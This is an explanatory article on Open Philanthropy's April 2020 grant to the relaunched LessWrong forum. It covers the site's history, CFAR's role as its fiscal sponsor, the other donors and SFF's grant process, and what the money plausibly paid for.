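# Open Philanthropy's early funding of the LessWrong 2.0 relaunch

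## The LessWrong relaunch and its legal home at the Center for Applied Rationality

LessWrong is an internet forum and community blog about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, launched it in February 2009 with essays he had written for Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Regulars generally assumed that anyone joining a discussion had read these essays, known as the Sequences. The site became the main online hub of the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in cognitive bias, probability and the long-term future of humanity. Activity later declined, and in 2017 a small team led by Oliver Habryka, who had earlier run conferences for the effective altruism movement, rebuilt the site as LessWrong 2.0.

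Donations paid for the work, including some from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Its earliest LessWrong grant in the public record is $300,000 in April 2020, about two and a half years after the new site opened to everyone. The team was not a charity at that point, and money for it went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on reasoning.

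### Why the old site declined

In February 2013 Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular writers, started the blog Slate Star Codex, and much of the community's attention followed him. Moderation was also going badly. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, users began discussing harassment by mass downvoting in June 2014. Moderators banned one offender the next month, but he apparently returned under another name in December. They banned another user for retaliatory downvoting at the end of 2015 and temporarily disabled downvoting a year later.

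In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka wrote that LessWrong's activity on almost all measures was four to five times its 2017 level and about twice the old site's peak. Those ratios imply that activity had fallen to roughly 40 to 50 percent of that peak by 2017. Much of the complaint at the time was about who had left.

In a Reddit comment that Habryka quoted in September 2017, Alexander blamed LessWrong's decline mostly on things that new software could not fix. Yudkowsky had a talent for making decision theory, metaphysics and self-help feel like parts of one subject, and for writing about odd ideas without sounding like a crank. Most of the people who wrote after him could do neither. The site had a norm against political argument, but nobody had explained it well or enforced it consistently. It also had two sections, Main for polished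 posts and Discussion for everything else, and authors who lacked confidence put everything in Discussion. Good writers left for their own blogs, Tumblr or Facebook, while newcomers kept arriving and found mostly other newcomers. Alexander worried that revival projects would try to reverse this last trend without addressing its causes.

Habryka thought most of these troubles arose because nobody had the motivation, the mandate and the resources to prevent LessWrong's decline. He argued that any online platform declines if no one looks after it, so the useful question was why LessWrong should ever have succeeded. Responsibility had been so diffuse that people kept waiting for someone else's project to solve the problem, and he admitted losing months that way himself. The old site's software, a copy of Reddit's code from about 2008, made this worse. By his account, adding link posts to it would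 have meant three weeks of collecting permissions and briefing a new contractor, while on the new code he could build the feature in an afternoon.

He answered the point about cranks with an analogy to universities, where undergraduates say naive things about their field for years before they contribute to it, and learn partly by having someone explain what is wrong with their ideas. He wanted newcomers to keep writing without making everyone else read the results. Under his plan, users would post to their own profiles, and moderators and members with high karma (points earned from other users' votes) would promote the best posts to the front page.

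This diagnosis suited someone about to ask for money, since staff and funding are a natural way to fix neglect. It answers Alexander's point about Yudkowsky less well, because no budget could replace him. Habryka replied that the community already had other writers of the right quality, including Alexander, and that most of their writing would fit well on LessWrong if the site were somewhere they wanted to post.

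Habryka argued for the relaunch by listing what he thought the old site had done well. People without formal credentials could contribute to intellectual progress, long posts found patient readers, and good writing stayed searchable and became common knowledge. He also drew on an argument by Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, that people working on hard problems, above all AI safety, make cumulative progress only if they can build on and correct one another's arguments. She thought this required a single place where everyone could be expected to have read the important posts, and that the community had lost such a place.

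### The relaunch and who held authority

Salamon, Matthew Graves and others began trying to revive the site in 2016. The domain lesserwrong.com was registered on 30 May 2017, and on 18 June Habryka announced a closed beta there in *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*. He and Ben Pace were working on the project full-time. Graves gave part-time support and oversight from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit where Yudkowsky works. The open beta began on 20 September 2017. On 11 March 2018 the team called a vote on whether to move the new site to LessWrong.com, and it replaced the old site that year.

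Graves, who posts under the name Vaniver, had the final say over the site. His title was "benevolent dictator for life", a phrase from open-source software for a leader whose decisions settle disputes. In a half-joking account on LessWrong's team page, team member Raymond Arnold says people noticed that nobody had a mandate to make sweeping changes, someone wrote "I vote for Vaniver", others agreed, and he became king. Habryka was the project lead and did most of the early programming, and Pace more or less co-ran the project with him. Yudkowsky gave occasional advice but no longer helped to run the site. The team floated the idea of a board he could sit on.

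Before the relaunch, one user had complained that he could not tell who owned LessWrong because its banner had three logos. The new arrangement settled who made decisions, but ownership remained split. The team page lists MIRI as the owner of the lesswrong.com domain and CFAR as the team's legal home. MIRI could in principle have pointed the domain elsewhere, but this would have given it little control over the software, because the team had published the code as open source.

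### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy was called the Open Philanthropy Project until late 2019 and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. It investigates possible grants and recommends them. Most of the money for these grants comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. An "Open Philanthropy grant" is usually one that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended and Good Ventures paid.

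The distinction hardly matters for most recipients, because the foundation normally follows the advice, but it came to matter a good deal for LessWrong. According to Habryka's appeal, by late 2024 Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund his organisation, although as far as he knew, most of Open Philanthropy's staff in the area still thought LessWrong was very much worth funding. Habryka is a former grantee describing a decision that went against him, and his explanation (concern for Moskovitz's reputation) is harder to check than the refusal itself. Moskovitz's position was not fixed. The 2026 grant table of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations for the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors, lists him beside Tallinn as a source of general support for the same organisation.

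Open Philanthropy had been recommending grants to CFAR itself since 2016, so by 2020 it had already dealt with the charity that would receive the LessWrong money.

### CFAR as the legal vehicle

In the United States, a donor can normally deduct a gift from taxable income only if it goes to a qualifying charity, usually one with status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Setting up such a charity takes time and paperwork, so a young project can instead find a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and accounts for money on the project's behalf.

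Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common forms of fiscal sponsorship. In Model A, the project becomes one of the sponsor's own programmes, its workers become the sponsor's employees, and it uses the sponsor's administrative systems. In Model C, a "pre-approved grant relationship", the sponsor passes money on as grants. LessWrong's arrangement looks like Model A, since Habryka said in 2017 that it was legally a project of CFAR, and the team later described itself as part of CFAR. Neither side seems to have published an agreement that would settle the question.

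A donation for LessWrong therefore went to CFAR, the only party in the arrangement that could give the donor a charity's receipt. CFAR recorded the money for LessWrong separately from its own workshop budget. Habryka's team decided how to spend it, and CFAR, as the legal entity, handled the accounts and the tax return. The two benefits Habryka named in 2017 were tax relief for donors and help with accounting. CFAR charged a fee for the service, which a later budget from the team includes in an $800,000 line for administration, overhead and miscellaneous projects without listing it separately.

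SFF's public table has separate columns for the organisation a grant is meant to support and the charity that receives it, so the arrangement is easy to follow over time.

| SFF round | Organisation supported | Receiving charity | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | LessWrong 2.0 | CFAR | General support |
| 2020, first half | LessWrong | CFAR | General support of LessWrong |
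| 2021, first half | LessWrong | CFAR | General support of LessWrong |
| 2021, second half | Lightcone Infrastructure | CFAR | General support of Lightcone Infrastructure |
| 2023, both halves | Lightcone Infrastructure | CFAR | General support of Lightcone Infrastructure |
| 2024, main round | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | General support |

SFF also lists separate grants to CFAR for its own work in the 2019 round and the first half of 2021. It was treating CFAR and LessWrong as two applicants, even though CFAR was the legal recipient of the grants for both. A recipient can spend a general support grant on any of its work, but a grant for "general support of LessWrong" is meant for whatever the LessWrong team does, not for CFAR's workshops. An Open Philanthropy grant for LessWrong in 2020 also had to go through CFAR.

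The team inside CFAR claims on its page to have "full autonomy" over its internal decisions and the website. Habryka went further in 2021, describing CFAR and his team as essentially different organisations with no overlap in management, except that the same person filed taxes and expenses for both. These are the team's own statements, but SFF's separate rows are consistent with them. The two groups still had personal ties, since Salamon had helped start the revival and Habryka was an instructor at CFAR.

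This kind of autonomy is a working arrangement and does not remove the sponsor's legal responsibility, as the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed. FTX had funded Habryka's team while CFAR was the team's sponsor, and in 2024 FTX's bankruptcy administrators sought the money back. CFAR is the first defendant named in the title of PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), although Habryka's team had run the programmes that FTX paid for.

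CFAR's tax filings are of limited use for tracing LessWrong's money, and grantmakers' databases and the team's own posts are better evidence. A US charity files one annual return, Form 990, for the whole legal entity, so the totals for income, spending and assets combine the workshops with the forum. The charity also reports the expenses of its three largest programmes, which may show roughly what LessWrong cost in a given year. It doesn't have to report a separate balance sheet for each programme, so the form doesn't show LessWrong's reserves. The public also can't use the form to match donors to LessWrong, because the published copy normally omits contributors' names. When a reader asked in 2021 how CFAR divided donations between itself and Habryka's team, the answer was to use the team's own donation link, and it didn't describe the bookkeeping.

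### From LessWrong to Lightcone

The team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure on 30 September 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure* entry. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, Habryka (2021) explained that the old name no longer covered the team's work, which now included grantmaking, events, support for other forums and office space for organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future. When asked whether Lightcone was now independent of CFAR, Habryka replied that it was still the same legal entity.

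The separation came later, though its exact date is uncertain. Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. existed by June 2024, when it appeared in the FTX case as a defendant alongside CFAR. Some of SFF's 2024 grants for Lightcone outside the main round still went to CFAR, but that year's main round lists Lightcone as its own receiving charity. In his appeal at the end of 2024, Habryka described Lightcone as a registered 501(c)(3). Charity Navigator's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc* entry confirms that status and gives a tax number, but dates neither. SFF therefore began paying Lightcone directly in 2024, though the company itself may be older.

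Lightcone soon began receiving grants on behalf of others, as CFAR had done for it. In SFF's 2024 round it was the receiving charity for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a separate project, and a year later it was also receiving grants for several independent researchers.

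## Open Philanthropy's grant of April 2020: amount, timing and stated reasons

In April 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a $300,000 grant to LessWrong for general support. It intended the money for LessWrong.com and for the team's work on other websites and projects in the rationalist and effective altruism communities. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers.) Open Philanthropy didn't name the other projects. The effective altruism movement's forum had been using the LessWrong team's code since 2019, so work on that code would presumably have qualified.

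Claire Zabel investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. She didn't write the public description of the grant, but she and LessWrong's staff reviewed it before publication. The date comes from Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support*, which gives only the month. Both funders list LessWrong as the grantee and leave out CFAR, its legal home.

The grant was small for Open Philanthropy's work on longtermist community-building (support for people who give priority to humanity's long-term future), which Claire Zabel had taken over from Nick Beckstead in early 2019. In a March 2022 post, Zabel put the area's commitments at about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. The LessWrong grant was a little over 1 percent of the 2020 figure. A renewal of $460,000 in May 2021 was about 50 percent larger, but less than 1 percent of that year's total.

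### Whether there was an earlier grant

No Open Philanthropy grant to LessWrong before April 2020 appears in the public record. The best evidence is a total on the EA Forum, where contributors counted $760,000 from Open Philanthropy to LessWrong and Lightcone as of July 2022, exactly the sum of the 2020 and 2021 grants. They took the total from Open Philanthropy's database entries for LessWrong, so it should include any earlier grant listed under that name, but it would not include one that Open Philanthropy never published.

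The grant descriptions support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Open Philanthropy often mentions previous support when it funds a grantee again, but it mentioned none in 2020. In the 2021 renewal, it noted that the money followed its April 2020 support. This note is limited evidence, because such notes may name only the most recent grant. In describing its 2020 grant to CFAR, for instance, Open Philanthropy mentioned a grant from January 2018 but not one from 2016. Some descriptions also omit the history altogether. Open Philanthropy's text on its September 2022 grants to Lightcone, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, contains no reference to the two LessWrong grants.

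Individual entries from 2018 and 2019 show no grant to LessWrong, though they don't cover the whole period. For January and February 2018, Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists two grants to CFAR and none to LessWrong. None of 20 grants that Good Ventures dates to April, May or June of that year went to LessWrong, nor did any of 20 more between July and September, when it gave $12 million to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A list of 25 Open Philanthropy grants from early 2019 includes MIRI and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, but not LessWrong. For most of 2019, the only evidence against an earlier grant is the EA Forum total and the lack of any reference to such a grant in 2020.

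Open Philanthropy lists seven grants to CFAR, worth about $4.3 million together. Three were for general support, four were for summer programmes, and none was for LessWrong. CFAR could have passed some of its 2018 general support to LessWrong, but there is no sign that it did.

In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka named Open Philanthropy, SFF and the FTX Future Fund as his organisation's three big funders, but he didn't date Open Philanthropy's first grant. It still seems most likely that Open Philanthropy made no earlier grant to LessWrong 2.0, and that SFF, which supported it in 2019, funded it before Open Philanthropy did.

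### The grants to CFAR

Open Philanthropy's general support for CFAR began earlier, and it explained that support more fully.

| Award date | Grantee | Amount | Stated length | Stated reason or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | CFAR | $1,035,000 | Two years | Bring talented people into effective altruism and AI safety; improve CFAR's management |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $1,000,000 | Two years | Evidence that CFAR's programmes improve careers |
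| February 2020 | CFAR | $375,000 | About one year | Same interest in workshops and careers; an "exit grant" |
| April 2020 | LessWrong | $300,000 | None | None beyond the site's aim |
| May 2021 | LessWrong | $460,000 | None | None beyond the site's aim |

In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR's management and operations were below the standard it normally expected. It made the grant anyway because it thought CFAR had already had some success in drawing talented people into work on AI risk, and that more money might help CFAR fix its weaknesses. It described how CFAR planned to spend each year's money. It also listed what it would check before renewing the grant, such as published measures of CFAR's impact and better accounting.

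The renewal followed in January 2018, with Beckstead as investigator. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*, CFAR had largely met its milestones for organisational improvement. Open Philanthropy would now judge CFAR mainly on whether it could show that its programmes led people into more valuable careers. LessWrong 2.0 had been in open beta for about four months by then, but the stated reasons for the renewal did not include it.

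Zabel investigated the last of the three grants. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant" that would give CFAR about a year of operating support. Open Philanthropy repeated its interest in workshops and careers, again without mentioning LessWrong. It didn't explain why it was ending its support, or whether CFAR had produced the evidence about careers that it had asked for two years earlier.

Within about two months, Open Philanthropy wound down general support for CFAR and began funding LessWrong, a project legally inside it. The same investigator handled both grants. Because the LessWrong team was autonomous, a funder could reasonably think well of the forum while losing interest in the workshops. Open Philanthropy named LessWrong as the grantee, treating it as separate from CFAR, much as SFF did.

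Open Philanthropy was ending only its general support for CFAR and was still willing to fund particular projects there. In 2022 it recommended another $700,000 to CFAR for the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), which teaches mathematically gifted high school students. Ending operating support for CFAR could also affect LessWrong, which still needed CFAR as its legal home. Whether Zabel considered this risk is unknown.

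### How little Open Philanthropy explained

Open Philanthropy's public case for the LessWrong grant is three sentences long. They give the amount, describe LessWrong as a community blog and website that "seeks to improve reasoning and decision-making", and list what the money is for. Open Philanthropy didn't argue that the site succeeds in this aim, or that $300,000 would help it do so. It published no budget, reservations or milestones. It reused the three sentences for the renewal, changing only the amount and adding a reference to April 2020, so there is no public assessment of the first year either.

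It also did not say how long the money should last. The two grants were thirteen months apart, so the money may have been meant to last about a year, but this is a guess.

Open Philanthropy's description of the LessWrong grant is sparse. It doesn't say whether Open Philanthropy valued better reasoning for its own sake or hoped that the site would bring more people into work on catastrophic risks. When Zabel investigated a $180,000 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) for a project incubator, Open Philanthropy added that it fell under work to grow the community of people researching humanity's long-run future. The LessWrong description has no such line. Its brevity doesn't necessarily mean that the decision was careless. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it was writing about the CFAR grant to share its thinking, because many of its supporters knew the organisation, which suggests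 that a long public explanation was optional.

### What its staff wrote later

Zabel's March 2022 post suggests the second motive, though she wrote it almost two years after the grant and didn't discuss LessWrong in it. Her team's goal was to enlarge and support the pool of people well placed to work on longtermist projects. A footnote adds that the team sometimes funded projects with other aims for their value in building the movement, and that its motives could then differ from those of the people running them. LessWrong fits this description well, since the LessWrong team wanted a good forum, while Zabel's job was to find and help people.

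She also wrote that many of the people she considered most impactful said rationalist materials and projects had helped them a lot. She worried that newcomers were adopting effective altruist beliefs without learning to evaluate or criticise them, and she wanted to fund more community-building centred on rationality. These are good reasons to support LessWrong, but she presented them as ideas for future spending, and they may have been stronger in 2022 than in 2020.

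She also wrote in the post that in earlier years she had spent much more time judging whether a proposal was good enough to fund, and had probably asked grantees for too much information for too long. If she was doing this in early 2020, LessWrong may well have had to make a detailed case in private.

The most specific evidence comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020, five to seven months after the grant. Zabel managed the project and her colleague Eli Rose carried it out. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they invited people whom they or their advisers expected to have especially valuable careers, mostly in longtermist work, and that about 200 replied. Open Philanthropy wanted to learn what had helped these people so that it could make better grants.

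The survey covered 34 organisations, pieces of writing and discussion venues. Rose put LessWrong in a "second tier" with CFAR and OpenAI because all three scored near the top on some measures and lower on others. The first tier included 80,000 Hours, CEA and Yudkowsky's writings. LessWrong's place is only limited evidence about the relaunch, since it combines the old site with LessWrong 2.0. Rose also thought most of the effects in the data dated from 2015 to 2018, and the new site opened near the end of that period.

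LessWrong looked much better when cost was taken into account. On one of the survey's measures, an influence earned 1 point for each respondent it had slightly helped to have a positive impact, 3 for each it had helped, and 10 for each it had helped a lot. It lost the same number of points for corresponding levels of harm. Open Philanthropy then weighted the points by its own rough estimate of the value of each respondent's career. Habryka's 2024 appeal reproduces a table of approximate costs per weighted point, which lists LessWrong 2.0 separately from the old site.

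| Organisation | Cost per weighted impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong 2.0 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| CEA and the EA Forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

By this measure, CFAR cost almost six times as much per point as LessWrong, the project it housed. The gap fits Open Philanthropy's decision to stop funding CFAR and fund LessWrong, but the survey can't have caused that decision, because both grants came before the survey. The results could have influenced LessWrong's larger renewal in May 2021. Rose described them as one of many inputs into grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy never said publicly whether they affected the renewal.

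The table is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy chose the organisations partly by how easily it could find their budgets, and Habryka removed one at that organisation's request, noting that it had ranked below LessWrong 2.0. More seriously, the survey was poorly suited to measuring harm. Rose acknowledged that it mostly captured success stories, since people whom these communities had driven away would rarely be among the respondents. Even in this favourable sample, rationalist organisations and writings tended to draw more negative reactions than the others.

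In a comment on Habryka's appeal, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of the Lightcone grants also cautioned that the table shows average cost, while a donor wants to know what an extra dollar would achieve. LessWrong's users write most of its content for free, so the site might keep much of its value with a smaller budget, and extra money might add little. The grantmaker guessed that returns fell off perhaps three to ten times more steeply than for many other grantees, but called the number "very made-up". If it is roughly right, the next dollar given to LessWrong could have no advantage over one given to 80,000 Hours, and perhaps much less of an advantage over one given to CFAR.

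The same grantmaker still thought LessWrong had greatly helped bring people and knowledge into AI safety. That is the clearest endorsement from inside Open Philanthropy, but it came more than four years after the first grant, when the site had a much longer record. The most likely explanation for the April 2020 grant is that Zabel saw LessWrong as a cheap way to help promising people find and do longtermist work, though Open Philanthropy's published reasons neither confirm nor contradict this.

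The first grant was small compared with the later funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million for Lightcone in September 2022 and $2.96 million in 2023, including a $370,000 exit grant for work other than LessWrong. Good Ventures then stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone.

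## What the money paid for, and who else paid

Other donors had been supporting LessWrong 2.0 for more than two years when Open Philanthropy made its first grant. By the start of the open beta in September 2017, the project had raised $80,000 from CEA and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, a software engineer who was also helping Habryka with the new site's architecture. Habryka planned to spend the money on salaries and maintenance, and expected to rely on donations for the foreseeable future. Ruben Bloom, who joined the team in 2019, later wrote in LessWrong's FAQ that the site made no money, and that he hoped this gave the team less reason to chase clicks.

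### The known funders

The next grant came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports work on risks to humanity's survival. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI gave CFAR $100,000 in February or March 2018 to develop LessWrong 2.0.

BERI's grant to LessWrong most likely came out of a donation of about $5 million that Jaan Tallinn made in December 2017 to fund BERI's grants programme. Open Philanthropy had recommended $403,890 to BERI that July, but for its core staff and its work with an AI research centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy is therefore unlikely to have paid for LessWrong indirectly two years before its own grant.

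SFF then took over much of BERI's grantmaking. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, also originally Tallinn's money, and kept it in a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants). Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb also made grants through SFF with their own money.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | CEA | $80,000 |
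| 2017 | Eric Rogstad | $10,000 |
| February or March 2018 | BERI | $100,000 |
| Third quarter of 2019 | SFF's own fund | $260,000 |
| First half of 2020 | SFF's own fund | $290,000 |
| First half of 2020 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $110,000 |
| First half of 2020 | Jed McCaleb, through SFF | $30,000 |
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $300,000 |

Open Philanthropy gave $300,000 of the $990,000 listed for 2019 and 2020, or about 30 percent. Its share was about 41 percent for 2020 alone and 25 percent for 2017 through 2020. Tallinn was the bigger backer. His own grant and the two from SFF's fund total $660,000, though other donors may have added to SFF's fund by 2020.

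These figures are rough and leave out small donors. SFF publishes recommendations, and it warned that some grants might not be made if they proved too difficult to carry out. The dates show when funders made or recommended grants, and the team may have spent the money much later.

Some of Tallinn's giving may be missing too. For the last quarter of 2019, the main table on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website lists only grants from SFF's own fund. It omits 15 grants from Tallinn himself, worth $1.09 million, that SFF announced that quarter. None of the 15 was for LessWrong, but the table also lists only grants from SFF's own fund for the previous quarter, when LessWrong received its $260,000. Tallinn could therefore have given LessWrong more that quarter without the table showing it. Any missing donation would lower Open Philanthropy's share, so 30 percent is probably a little too high.

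### How SFF chose, and who advised it

In SFF's round for the third quarter of 2019, LessWrong received $260,000 of the $880,000 listed, slightly less than 80,000 Hours received. In the round for the first half of 2020, it received $430,000, the largest total for any organisation and nearly a quarter of the $1.82 million in the round.

SFF makes these choices with the S-Process, short for "simulation process". A small group of recommenders reviews the applicants, and each estimates how much good every further dollar would do at each organisation. A spreadsheet uses these estimates to simulate what would happen if the funders delegated their money to the recommenders in different ways. The funders decide how much weight each recommender gets. In the last round of 2019, they could also adjust the final amounts.

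The system favours organisations that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. A large grant to LessWrong therefore doesn't show that the whole group thought highly of it. Conflicts of interest also matter more under this system, because one enthusiastic recommender can strongly affect the outcome.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists Habryka and Rogstad among the six recommenders for the last quarter of 2019. The other three who agreed to be named were Alex Flint, Alex Zhu and Andrew Critch. SFF listed no grant to LessWrong in that round, but it listed $200,000 for CFAR, made up of $150,000 from its own fund and $50,000 from Tallinn.

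SFF's announcement contains no rule about conflicts of interest. Each recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but a funder could still make the grant. Funders and recommenders could also talk as much as they liked outside the process.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists the same two men as the only named recommenders for the second half of 2020, and again LessWrong isn't among the recipients. It's less clear who advised on the two rounds that did fund LessWrong in these years. Habryka, LessWrong's leader, was one of six recommenders, four of them named, in the first half of 2021, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), but LessWrong still received $1,055,000 from Tallinn in that round, more than all the listed funding for 2019 and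 2020 together. Habryka may have left his own project to the other five recommenders, so his presence in the round doesn't show that he assessed it.

There were other ties. Critch had co-founded both CFAR and BERI, and he set up SFF with Tallinn's support. Habryka had previously worked at CEA, and Rogstad was working on the site he donated to. Such ties are to be expected in a small community where the people who understood the project best already knew each other, but they make the early grants weak evidence of what an outsider would have thought of LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's grant is somewhat better evidence, since Open Philanthropy had its own staff and process.

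### The team and what it cost

In 2017 several people helped Habryka and Pace, part-time or temporarily. Harmanas Chopra worked on the karma system and interviewed many of the site's users with Habryka. Arnold did part-time web development.

Arnold later left a job at Spotify and joined the core team, though it isn't clear when he went full-time. Bloom had studied electrical engineering and philosophy, and had worked as a data scientist and product manager. By April 2020, Open Philanthropy was funding an established team that included at least Habryka, Pace, Arnold and Bloom. LessWrong's current team page doesn't show who was on the team then, because it includes people who arrived years later.

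The team doesn't seem to have published salaries or a budget for 2018 to 2020. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2018 doesn't list LessWrong as a separate programme. The three programmes it does list (workshops, research and training, and "specialized programs") account for all of CFAR's programme spending that year, $1,923,972. LessWrong's costs were probably included in that total, most naturally under specialised programmes, which covered work that fitted CFAR's mission but belonged in neither of the other two.

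CFAR's 2020 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* is more useful because it lists LessWrong 2.0 separately, with expenses of $449,672. That made it CFAR's second-largest programme, after the main workshops at $603,803. CFAR also spent $441,495 on management and general costs, which it didn't divide between programmes, so LessWrong's full cost may have been higher.

CFAR reported on its tax return that it paid no employee or independent contractor more than $100,000 in 2020. Anyone it paid on the LessWrong team therefore received no more than that from CFAR, which is modest for experienced programmers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The return lists individual pay only for CFAR's own officers, the highest-paid of whom received about $71,000 before benefits.

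### How much of the grant the team needed in 2020

At the 2020 rate of spending, $300,000 would have paid for about eight months of LessWrong. But the $430,000 from SFF's round in the first half of the year was already enough to cover almost 96 percent of the year's expenses.

A rough calculation suggests that much of the new money was still unspent in December. LessWrong's listed grants for 2020 total $730,000, and CFAR reported another $39,492 in revenue from the project. Subtracting the year's expenses leaves $319,820. CFAR's net assets restricted by donors to particular purposes grew by a similar amount that year, $318,430.

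The two figures are very close, but this could partly be coincidence. CFAR may have held restricted money for other projects, the calculation leaves out small donations to LessWrong, and some of the grants may have arrived in a different year. Still, LessWrong probably ended 2020 with a few hundred thousand dollars more than it had at the start. If so, Open Philanthropy's grant at first mostly added to the team's reserve.

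That could still have been valuable, because a project with a year of money in the bank can hire and plan ahead more easily than one that might run out in the autumn, and its leader can spend less time fundraising. SFF also recommended nothing for LessWrong in the second half of 2020, so the team may have needed the reserve until the large grants of 2021.

### What the team had built

Most of the site's main features predate April 2020. The team built the new software on Vulcan, a framework for building forums, and then changed it extensively.

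Bloom's FAQ, first published in June 2019 and since edited by the team, explains how the site works. Votes from users with more karma count for more. Users can also hold down the vote button to cast a "strong vote", which moves a score further than an ordinary vote.

Weighted voting makes it harder to repeat the mass downvoting that had plagued the old site, because someone who comes back under a new name starts with a weak vote. Its drawback is that popular users gain influence over who becomes popular next. If established members share a mistaken view, weighted voting could make it harder for a newcomer to correct them.

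The site also lets users post on almost any subject, but moderators decide which posts go on the front page, where most visitors will see them. Front-page posts should be relevant to the site's main topics, stay useful beyond the current news, and try to explain rather than persuade. Everything else remains a "personal blogpost", which readers can find on the author's profile or choose to include in their feed.

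The site ranks front-page posts with the formula used by Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, so posts rise with votes and fall with age. Moderators also pick about three "curated" posts a week, which they place at the top of the home page and email to subscribers.

This design largely follows Habryka's 2017 plan, which was meant to give newcomers time to learn. Leading commenters he interviewed typically said they had needed three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often, and six to eight to feel comfortable posting often. The design does less about the loss of Yudkowsky, which Alexander had also blamed for the decline. The team's closest answer was a library of core readings, including Yudkowsky's Sequences and a collection of Alexander's essays, which gave users some common background.

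### Sister sites, the annual review and the books

The team also built the AI Alignment Forum, launched in 2018 for AI safety researchers to discuss technical work. It shares user accounts with LessWrong, and everything on it automatically appears on LessWrong too. Each post has an ordinary score, which counts all votes, and a second score, which counts only votes from people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum. Readers can therefore see what the specialists thought of a post separately from its general popularity.

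This may have been one of the more attractive parts of the project for a funder interested in humanity's long-term future. It gave researchers a forum of their own and put their work in front of LessWrong's larger readership. Not every reader wanted the technical posts, and Bloom wrote that he was "advocating strongly" for an easy way to filter them out.

The EA Forum shared LessWrong's code, so improvements to the software could help both communities at little extra cost. CEA ran the EA Forum, so it got some practical benefit from the project it had helped start.

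In late 2019 the team began an annual review, in which users nominate, criticise and vote on posts from an earlier year. Waiting a year helps separate posts that people still find useful from those that were merely exciting when they came out. The first review covered posts from 2018, and the team turned a selection of the best into a set of books, which went on sale in December 2020.

The books are the clearest example of something the team finished after Open Philanthropy's grant. CFAR's balance sheet showed no inventory at the start of 2020 and $20,021 at the end. CFAR sold $65,424 of goods that year and had $39,491 left after subtracting their cost. That is within a dollar of the revenue it reported for LessWrong, so nearly all of the sales must have been LessWrong's, and presumably they were of the books. The sales more than covered the cost of the copies sold, but that cost leaves out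 the staff time spent making the books, which the grant could have helped to pay for.

The grant could also have paid for running and moderating the site and maintaining the shared code. It can't have paid for the first version of the software, the launch of the Alignment Forum or the start of the annual review, because all three came before the grant.

### Why activity figures can't settle the grant's effect

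Activity on the site rose several-fold between 2017 and late 2024, according to Habryka's comparison, which is the broadest measure of the relaunch. In January 2025 the mailing list for curated posts had more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half of them opened each email. Both suggest that the relaunch worked, in that many more people were using the site.

Neither provides much evidence about April 2020. Habryka's comparison starts almost three years before the grant and ends more than four years after it. During that time, the COVID-19 pandemic moved much of social life online, and public interest in AI grew greatly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. LessWrong also received far larger grants from 2021 onwards. An outside evaluation by the researcher Nuño Sempere appeared in June 2021, a month after Open Philanthropy renewed its support, so it couldn't have influenced either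 grant.

SFF's money nearly covered the team's spending in 2020, so the site would probably have stayed online and kept most of its staff without Open Philanthropy. The effect of the $300,000 depends on what Habryka would have done with a smaller reserve, such as putting off a hire or dropping the books. Monthly traffic figures for 2020 would narrow the period, but they can't show what he would have done.
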